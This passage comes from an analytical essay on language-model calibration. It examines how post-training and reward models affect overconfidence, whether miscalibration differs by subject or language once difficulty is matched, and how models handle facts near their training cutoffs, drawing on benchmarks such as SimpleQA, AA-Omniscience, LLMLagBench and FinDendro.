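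The difference between the two training objectives suggests a reason. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and let q be the probability the model assigns to the first. Pretraining rewards the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually follows, while a simple reward for correct answers depends only on how often the model is right:

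$$\text{pretraining: } 0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q) \qquad \text{correctness: } 0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$$

The first expression is highest when q is 0.6, the calibrated probability. The second keeps rising until q is 1, so a model that fully optimised it would always give the first answer, with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect.

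*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found a pattern that fits this account. The base version and a version trained further on example answers, with the same kind of objective as pretraining, were better calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covered only one family of models, but it suggests that the kind of post-training affects calibration.

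Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made a broader comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, testing smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU using the token probabilities of all four options. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The total increase in ECE ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for Gemma 3 4B.

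Base models' explicitly stated confidence was also better calibrated, but their ECE still ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 when they gave it as a percentage. The evidence for good calibration in base models therefore comes mainly from token probabilities, and post-training can't be the only source of poorly calibrated stated confidence.

### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could affect stated confidence more directly. People compare pairs of replies, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by attaching random confidence scores to replies. Given two copies of the same reply, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3,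 the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if the reply had lost the original comparison. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than when neither reply had a score.

This shows that reward models can favour confidence regardless of quality, but that preference had only a small effect on the trained assistant in at least one case. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, answering without reasoning first, before and after reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues report accuracy and ECE. Their sum approximates mean confidence if the model was overconfident throughout, which is likely where ECE is large.

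| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Approximate confidence before | Approximate confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 12.2% | 11.0% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 98% | 99% |
| Counting objects | 48.3% | 49.1% | 50.5 | 50.8 | 99% | 100% |
| Science questions | 87.3% | 91.1% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 97% | 98% |
| Common sense | 71.8% | 76.4% | 20.8 | 17.3 | 93% | 94% |
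| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 50.5% | 43.1 | 40.8 | 91% | 91% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.1% | 46.5% | 46.1 | 42.5 | 87% | 89% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, but Llama's ECE fell on four of these six tests because accuracy improved more than confidence rose. When a Mistral model answered the same way, its ECE rose on five of the six, though by less than 2 points each time. Llama's confidence was already high and nearly flat before this stage. On school mathematics it was about 98%, although only one answer in eight was right. The preference for confident replies may therefore have reinforced existing overconfidence.

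### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models give an answer higher confidence when it appears to be their own. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of the four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for every option, measuring confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

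| Way of measuring confidence | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

These are averages over the six models. The paper's headline figure, that models assign up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers, matches the average for the verbal scale. The difference for individual models ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B when stating a percentage to 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

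Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. If sycophancy were the main cause, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers. Treating its own answers this way is partly reasonable in ordinary use, because a model usually gives the option it rates most likely. It was a mistake in the experiment, where the researchers had supplied the answers and three quarters of them were wrong, so the effect may be a different size in ordinary use. The wording of the percentage question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for some of the gap.

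GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures. The effect appeared outside multiple-choice questions too, but it was not consistently larger in one subject. Measured by the probability of "true", the average gap was larger on school mathematics (19.5 points) than on open-ended MMLU questions (7.5). Measured by stated percentages, it was smaller on school mathematics (10.1 points) than on the MMLU questions (16.5).

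Presenting a model's answer as the user's brought calibration close to the base models' level without further training. Xu and colleagues had reduced overconfidence on hard questions by asking for a confidence estimate before the answer, which also prevents the model from treating its own reply as evidence. Both results suggest that some overconfidence arises when a model judges an answer it has already given.

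### How far a habit of guessing explains uneven calibration

A general push towards confidence doesn't by itself make calibration uneven. The earlier model was right on 90% of geography questions and 60% of law questions, and its confidence matched its accuracy. If post-training adds 8 points to its confidence in both subjects, it becomes overconfident by 8 points in both. If post-training instead raises its confidence to 95% on everything, it becomes overconfident by 5 points in geography and 35 in law, but only because it is less accurate in law.

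In the second case, the guessing view makes the same prediction as the difficulty view with a slope of zero. Post-training may help explain why the slope is so shallow. But the guessing view can explain differences between equally difficult subjects only if rewards vary by subject.

Such variation is plausible because developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Automatic checking is easy for mathematics and code, and much harder for an essay on the causes of a war. But a single subject can include both kinds of task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts factual questions as checkable, because a program can look up the answer in a database. A developer could therefore reward a model for giving the right date of a battle but not for explaining the battle's outcome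 well.

It's also unclear which subjects should be better calibrated. Automatic checking gives a model accurate feedback, which might improve calibration in mathematics. But the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model's confidence is 55% or 99%, so checking could just as well encourage overconfidence.

The evidence from mathematics favours the second possibility. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct mathematics answers raised its accuracy but also raised its overconfidence on a competition test from 0.312 to 0.362. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) gave a smaller Qwen3 model similar training. Average accuracy rose by almost 13 points, but discrimination fell on four of five tests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that a correctness reward doesn't produce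 calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

Comparisons between subjects also provide little evidence that automatic checking improves calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were worse calibrated on mathematics and logic than on trivia. Claude's ECE on logic rose from 0.341 before it answered to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. These comparisons did not hold difficulty constant, so they can't isolate the effect of rewards.

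How models solve problems in different subjects could also produce such differences. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering and found the largest improvement on mathematics and smaller gains on factual recall. Working through a calculation can reveal a mistake or a missing step, but writing down a date reveals little about whether it is right. The paper's finding differs from Claude's result on logic, but in both cases the effect of answering depends on the task, even if the rewards are the same across tasks.

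*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether training in checkable subjects affects other subjects. It compares ordinary assistants with reasoning models on factual questions. The accuracy and ECE figures in the table cover only questions that every model in a group attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
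|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, imitating a reasoning model | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, imitating a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
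| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In all three groups, the reasoning models attempted far more questions. This suggests that a habit of answering learned in mathematics and code can carry over to factual recall. But the Qwen models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's worked answers abstained about as rarely as those trained with reinforcement learning, so a reward for correct answers isn't necessary to produce the habit. Calibration, measured by ECE, worsened in the Qwen models but improved from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which was also more accurate.

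Improvements in calibration may also carry over from one subject to another. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model rewarded for calibration and trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on SimpleQA. If training in one subject affects confidence in others this readily, rewards that differ by subject may not produce equally large differences in calibration.

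A direct test would train two copies of one base model, rewarding one for correct answers only in mathematics and the other only in history. Researchers could then compare how overconfident the two copies are on mathematics and history questions that are equally difficult for both. None of these studies ran such a test, and there is little evidence so far that subject-dependent rewards explain why calibration varies between subjects.

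## Whether subject matters once difficulty is accounted for

A model may be badly calibrated on law only because legal questions are hard for it. To test whether law itself makes a difference, researchers need to compare the model's calibration on law with its calibration on another subject where it is right equally often. In the 1970s experiment, researchers made this comparison with psychology graduate students and found them no better calibrated on psychology than on general knowledge.

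Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly in both tax law and medieval history. If its confidence depends only on difficulty, it should be equally overconfident in both. Under the thin-data view, it should be more overconfident in tax law if the tax questions are about minor clauses of famous statutes and the history questions are about people it has hardly come across, because familiar names weaken its signal that it doesn't know the answer. Under the guessing view, its overconfidence should differ between the subjects only if post-training rewarded answers differently in each, perhaps because a program could check the tax answers but not the history ones.

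A calibration gap between subjects with equal accuracy would therefore be evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show which of the other two views is right. Finding no gap would fit both the difficulty view and a general habit of guessing that affects every subject equally.

### Dates, numbers, people and places

The closest comparison sorts questions by the type of answer they need, not by academic subject. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave nine models the SimpleQA questions and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The results by type cover 1,418 questions about dates, 663 about numbers, 1,041 about people and 427 about places. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The actual winner was Michio Sugeno, a much less famous researcher.

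Chhikara singles out questions about people as a persistent calibration problem. These questions were the hardest type on average, but the models were not consistently worse calibrated on them than on other questions of equal difficulty. Seven of the nine models had at least one pair of question types with accuracies less than one percentage point apart. For each of those models, the table shows which of those pairs had the largest ECE gap.

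| Model | Types compared | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Numbers, people | 29.7%, 28.7% | 0.53, 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Numbers, people | 19.0%, 18.2% | 0.65, 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | Numbers, places | 10.6%, 10.5% | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | Numbers, people | 10.1%, 9.3% | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dates, numbers | 4.9%, 5.4% | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dates, people | 3.5%, 3.2% | 0.85, 0.81 |
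| Gemma 2 9B | Numbers, people | 4.7%, 4.7% | 0.78, 0.84 |

Gemma's accuracy on dates was also within a point of the other two, which makes nine matched pairs in all. The average ECE gap was 3 points and the largest was 6. Questions about people had the lower ECE in four of the six pairs that included them. Chance could explain GPT-4o's gap, since the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2 points. Gemma's gap is probably too large to be chance, but Gemma did not attempt a third of all SimpleQA questions, and it's unclear what a confidence score means when there is no answer.

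These gaps are small compared with the overall miscalibration, which was above 0.5 in every row, so most of the error was common to all four types.

The Llama models show some sign that subject has an effect beyond difficulty. All four were right less often on dates than on places, yet their confidence, estimated as the sum of accuracy and ECE, was about 6 to 10 points higher on dates, which difficulty alone can't explain.

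The prompt may have made confidence look flatter. Of its six worked examples, the four with a straightforward answer had confidences between 66% and 91%. The other two, on the best healthcare system and Einstein's favourite food, had 25%. A model that followed this pattern would give high confidence on every SimpleQA question, because they all have definite answers.

Chhikara also turned the questions into multiple-choice ones by adding three wrong answers that GPT-4o mini had written. The averages for the nine models show how much this changed the comparison:

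| Type | Accuracy, open | ECE, open | Approximate confidence, open | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options | Approximate confidence, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11.6% | 0.72 | 84% | 51.3% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Numbers | 11.4% | 0.72 | 83% | 47.4% | 0.30 | 77% |
| People | 9.3% | 0.71 | 80% | 58.7% | 0.22 | 81% |
| Places | 16.7% | 0.63 | 80% | 47.8% | 0.32 | 80% |

Places had the lowest ECE in the open format and the highest with answer options. Confidence on places and people hardly changed between formats, so nearly all of the reversal came from accuracy. Options raised accuracy most on questions about people, perhaps because the wrong names were easy to rule out. GPT-4o was about equally accurate on people and numbers in the open format, but with options it got 82.5% of the questions about people right and 62.1% of those about numbers. Two subjects that are equally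 hard in one format may differ in difficulty in another, and a ranking of subjects by ECE may reflect the format of the test.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) directly covers subjects such as law and medicine, as distinct from categories such as dates and places. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks language models. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

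An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and used the results of models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. The objection about filtered questions therefore applies here too. Models answer without a search tool, and the prompt tells them that it's better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct.

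With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the test's two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention.

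In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues report accuracy for all four models in the table, hallucination rates for all but Claude 4.1 Opus, and the index for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other figures are approximate values calculated from the formulas.

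| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but the answers it gave were correct about as often as GPT-5's. It abstained far more often because it had much less knowledge. A model that refused every question would have scored zero on the index and ranked fourth, since only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

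Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience* in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the new figures are not comparable with those from 2025. On the results page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at maximum reasoning effort, with an index of 67 and accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

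The lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model can have a low rate without knowing much. Claude Fable 5.2's results show that wide knowledge doesn't guarantee a low rate.

Different models lead in different domains. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in that last domain despite ranking sixteenth overall.

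These rankings don't show that any model is worse calibrated on law than on health. Jackson and colleagues published the domain scores as a chart with colours scaled separately for each domain, from its lowest score to its highest, so a model with the same colour in law and health could have very different scores. The page for version 1.1 uses the same kind of chart, and neither source gives numerical accuracy or hallucination rates by domain.

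### Knowing less and guessing more

Even exact index scores for each domain would not show why a model did worse in one of them. It might know less about law than about business, or it might know as much but be more willing to guess. In this example, both possibilities give the same index for law:

| Subject | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 25% |
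| Law, if the model knows less | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25 | 25% |
| Law, if the model guesses more | 60 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 88% |

Accuracy and hallucination rate together distinguish the two cases. But even when accuracy is equal, hallucination rates can differ without a difference in calibration.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers whenever it is at least 50% sure. In one subject, it is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions out of 100 and has almost no idea about the rest. It answers those 50 and gets 45 right. Of the 55 questions it didn't get right, it answered 5 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 9%. In another subject, it is 60% sure of its answers to 75 questions and has almost no idea about the other 25. It again gets 45 right, but it answers 30 of the remaining 55 wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 55%. Its accuracy, threshold for answering and calibration are the same in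 both subjects. The rates differ because it has firm knowledge of half the questions in one subject and partial knowledge of most of them in the other.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the high score of Claude 4.1 Opus to stronger calibration. They may be right, but the test doesn't record the model's confidence, so it can't confirm their explanation or show whether models are more miscalibrated on law or medicine than the difficulty of those subjects predicts.

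Other researchers could ask models for their confidence on the public questions, which made up a tenth of the original set. But there are only 600 of them, an average of 100 per domain and 14 per topic. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, larger than most of the gaps in Chhikara's matched pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public set for results by domain.

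### Six subjects with one question template

Subjects also differ in how people phrase questions about them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* removes most of this variation. Each of its 12,000 questions asks a model to name one thing that meets a condition, such as a person who received a certain award between two given years. The questions are split evenly among six subjects: awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages.

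Difficulty still varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B was right nearly every time about rivers and languages but much less often about regions and awards, mainly because of how the researchers built the questions. A river question could list three rivers and accept any country that one of them flows through. An award question required the model to match a winner to the right years without confusing that winner with many similar ones. Harder river questions could presumably reverse the order.

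Llama's confidence was higher in the subjects where its accuracy was higher, so it at least moved in the right direction as difficulty changed. However, the paper shows the results by subject only in a chart, without the figures needed to calculate how much confidence differs between subjects of equal accuracy. The test also covered only fairly well-known awards, offices, rivers and languages, so it provides little evidence about obscure ones.

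The number of correct answers can create a false difference between subjects. Each subject had equal numbers of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B at the two extremes:

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
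| Overconfidence, by stated confidence | +47 points | +31 points |
| Overconfidence, by agreement | +3 points | −26 points |

Having more correct answers made the questions easier but reduced agreement among the model's answers. When asked repeatedly for a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, a model may alternate between Martin Perl and Frederick Reines. Both are right, but the method counts the variation as doubt. A subject in which questions often have several good answers would look underconfident by this measure, even if the model were as well calibrated there as in other subjects.

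### The same questions in different languages

Translation allows a closer match, because researchers can keep the subject matter the same and change only the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou gave models 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include an expression of confidence with each answer, such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure", and native or advanced speakers rated how strong these expressions were.

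GPT-4o's accuracy was 81% in English and between 76% and 78% in the other four languages, but its wording varied far more. Strong expressions made up 80% of the total in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English, while 59% of the expressions in Japanese were weak. These differences broadly match how people use the languages. Japanese speakers, for example, tend to hedge more.

Among GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. Multiplying these rates by how often it used strong wording shows that about 5% of all its answers in English were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 8% in German and 14% in Mandarin. Accuracy in German and Mandarin differed by only two points, so difficulty can explain little of the gap. The Mandarin figure is the least certain, because the people rating the expressions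 agreed least in that language.

Readers may correct for some of this variation. Rathi and colleagues also asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a reply or look up the answer. Participants were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese hedge seems to convey less doubt than its English translation. But they also relied on strongly worded replies more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%).

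Confidence stated as a number seems to vary less with language. *Beyond Calibration* translated its trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, a language of western India. ECE changed by at most 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and 0.051 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two studies used different models and languages, but together they suggest that linguistic custom affects the words models use to express confidence more than the percentages they give.

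A question's subject can also affect a model's wording even when answering requires no knowledge of it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and asked them to choose a phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe the prediction. The same probabilities appeared as forecasts about floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the aurora.

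"Calibration" in this experiment means that a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Context changed calibration in most of the models, but no context was consistently better or worse, and high-stakes subjects did not differ systematically from low-stakes ones. GPT-5.4 was almost unaffected by context, and its phrases were within 8 percentage points of experts' interpretations on average. Most of the other models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Because the effect varies in direction between models and nearly disappears in the strongest one, it is unlikely to explain why models in general would be miscalibrated on a subject such as medicine.

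### Local knowledge

The largest published calibration gap is on local facts. For *Beyond Calibration*, three native Marathi speakers also wrote 201 questions from regional news reports that predated the models' cutoffs. One question asks which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023. The table gives ECE for confidence stated before and after the model answered.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
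|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Language can't account for much of the increase, since translating the trivia made little difference. Discrimination was also poor on the local questions. GPT-5.4's AUROC before answering was 0.521, barely better than chance, though it was only 0.567 on the English trivia.

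The thin-data view predicts this pattern for places and politicians that a model recognises but knows little about. But the difficulty view could explain it too. If GPT-5.4 was equally confident on both sets and its accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on the local questions, its ECE before answering would have risen by about as much as it did. The paper doesn't report accuracy on either set, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain at equal accuracy. Its author also cautions that the sets differ in more than locality. For instance, the trivia questions had been public since 2017, while the local ones were new and graders could give partial credit on them.

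Answering the local questions improved calibration, lowering ECE by 0.134 for GPT-5.4 and 0.123 for Claude, while ECE barely changed on the trivia. The answers were the same in both measurements, so the improvement must have come from changes in the confidence figures. Trying to recall a local fact apparently gave the models some evidence that they didn't know it, which reading the question alone had not done.

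## Whether recent events pose a separate problem

Recent events may be hard for language models because little training text covers them. If so, recency is a form of obscurity, and the thin-data view already explains the difficulty. But a date can also provide a clue that an obscure name can't. If a model encodes roughly when its training data end, it could infer from the date alone that the data contain no reports of an election held a year later.

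How much a model has read about an event depends on when the event happened. An event shortly before the training cutoff appears in the training data, but not often. An event after the cutoff doesn't appear at all, even though its outcome is public. A fact that has changed since the cutoff, such as who leads a country, may appear thousands of times with the old answer. When a model forecasts something that hasn't happened yet, nobody knows the answer.

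### Why knowledge fades before the stated cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years. An election produces news reports in its first weeks, then analyses, memoirs and passing mentions in articles about later elections. Suppose it produces 400 documents in the first month and 50 in each month after that. Training data that end one month after the election contain 400 documents about it, while data that end three years after contain 400 + 35 × 50 = 2,150. Training data therefore contain relatively few documents about events in the last months before the cutoff, even if the developer collects every page published in those months.

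Old text also makes up much of any new collection. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to estimate when open models' knowledge ends, and found that this date can differ from the stated cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues explain in *LLMLagBench* (2025) that the causes included outdated material in new web crawls and failures to remove duplicate documents.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Pęzik and colleagues used a method that also works on commercial models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, with about seven questions for each week, and instructed it to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

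| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops in score | Abstention before first drop | Abstention after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped about ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops like the one in February 2023 mark separate phases of training. But Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Mistral Medium also dropped in the second half of that month. Four developers are unlikely to have shared a training schedule, so the cause may be the web data they have in common, or a change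 in how hard the questions were.

A stated cutoff is therefore a poor guide to when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable.

### How models respond to events after the cutoff

The rise in abstention after the last drop shows that many models detect that they lack information about later events, but how often they abstain varies greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted only about 5% of the questions after its last drop. GPT-OSS-120B attempted 68%, with an average score of 0.19. Any answer that earned credit scored at least 1, so GPT-OSS-120B can have earned credit on no more than 19% of the questions and must have answered at least 49% wrongly. By the same reasoning, Gemma 3 4B answered at least 73% wrongly.

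Models don't seem to determine when to abstain by comparing an event's date with a memorised cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, but it answered questions about 2024 well and began to abstain often only on events from around the end of that year. Some questions also contain no date, such as one asking when the actor Adan Canto died (January 2024). A model with an earlier cutoff might have data about Canto but none about his death, and the thin-data view predicts a confident mistake in that situation.

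Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise in abstention with a larger set of questions in *TiEBe*. They wrote more than 23,000 questions about events from 2015 to April 2025, using news reports and other sources cited in Wikipedia's yearly summaries, and tested nine models. Accuracy was fairly stable across events from 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, but fell for those from 2023–2025. Most models also refused to answer questions about this last period much more often. Sabiá-3, a model trained mainly on Brazilian data, refused unusually often even on events before its training cutoff, so a high refusal rate on questions about recent events isn't by itself evidence that a model distinguishes them from older ones.

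*TiEBe* also shows that old events can be obscure. On events before 2023, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine of the 22 countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. These events all happened before or near the start of each model's final year of training data. Researchers can therefore study recency and obscurity separately by comparing old events in thinly covered countries with recent events in well-covered ones. Almeida and colleagues recorded accuracy and refusals but not confidence, so their results can't show which group of events makes models more overconfident.

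On EHQ-3000, models scored better on events after the training cutoff than on obscure facts. This also suggests that missing training data are easier to detect than sparse training data.

### What models know and claim to know about dated facts

The most detailed comparison of models' knowledge and self-knowledge over time comes from finance. Investors who test a forecasting model on past prices need to know that it isn't remembering them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test of whether a model can report this reliably. It has 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures (such as inflation and exchange rates), 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy.

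Each fact appears in several questions. One asks the model to choose the right value. Another lists every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model doesn't know and is guessing. A single choice therefore gives both the model's answer and its claim about whether it knows that answer. For June 2023 inflation, for example, the model could choose 3.0% as something it knows or 3.0% as a guess.

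Many of these questions are easy to answer without remembering the fact. Repeating the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those out when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight when they averaged accuracy. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which chance accuracy is about 27%.

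GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. On those it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. Some of these were lucky guesses. If A is accuracy, g is the chance of guessing correctly and k is the share of facts the model knows, then

$$A = k + (1-k)g, \qquad k = \frac{A-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.61-0.27}{1-0.27} \approx 0.47$$

GPT-5 therefore knew roughly 47% of the facts it claimed not to know. The formula assumes that each answer reflects either full knowledge or a blind guess, so partial knowledge makes the figure approximate.

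The comparison of 76% with 38% also needs adjusting, because the two figures cover different sets of facts and the higher one includes guesses. The next table uses the controlled facts for both shares. The share claimed comes from the published counts, and the share known comes from the formula above.

| Model | Accuracy | Known, after removing guesses | Claimed to know | Accuracy when claiming to know | Accuracy when not |
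|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

After these corrections, only GPT-5 clearly knows more than it claims to, although Qian and colleagues conclude that this is true of most frontier models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claimed to know roughly as many facts as they knew, while Llama claimed to know more than twice as many as it knew. Even when the totals match, a model's claims can be wrong about which facts it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was only moderately more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on the rest.

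GPT-5's 61% accuracy on facts it said it didn't know also combines two periods. Up to its measured cutoff, it was right on 75% of these facts. After that date, it said it didn't know virtually every fact and was right on 33%, not far above chance. So it understated its knowledge of earlier facts, but its disclaimers about recent ones were roughly accurate. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also said they didn't know at least 96% of facts after their measured cutoffs, compared with 78% for Llama.

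For some models, a fact's date explains much of the link between claiming to know the fact and answering correctly. GPT-5 was 34 points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on facts it didn't, but the difference fell to 18 points when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 17 points to 8. For GPT-4o and Llama, most of the difference remained, so their claims helped predict accuracy even among facts of similar age.

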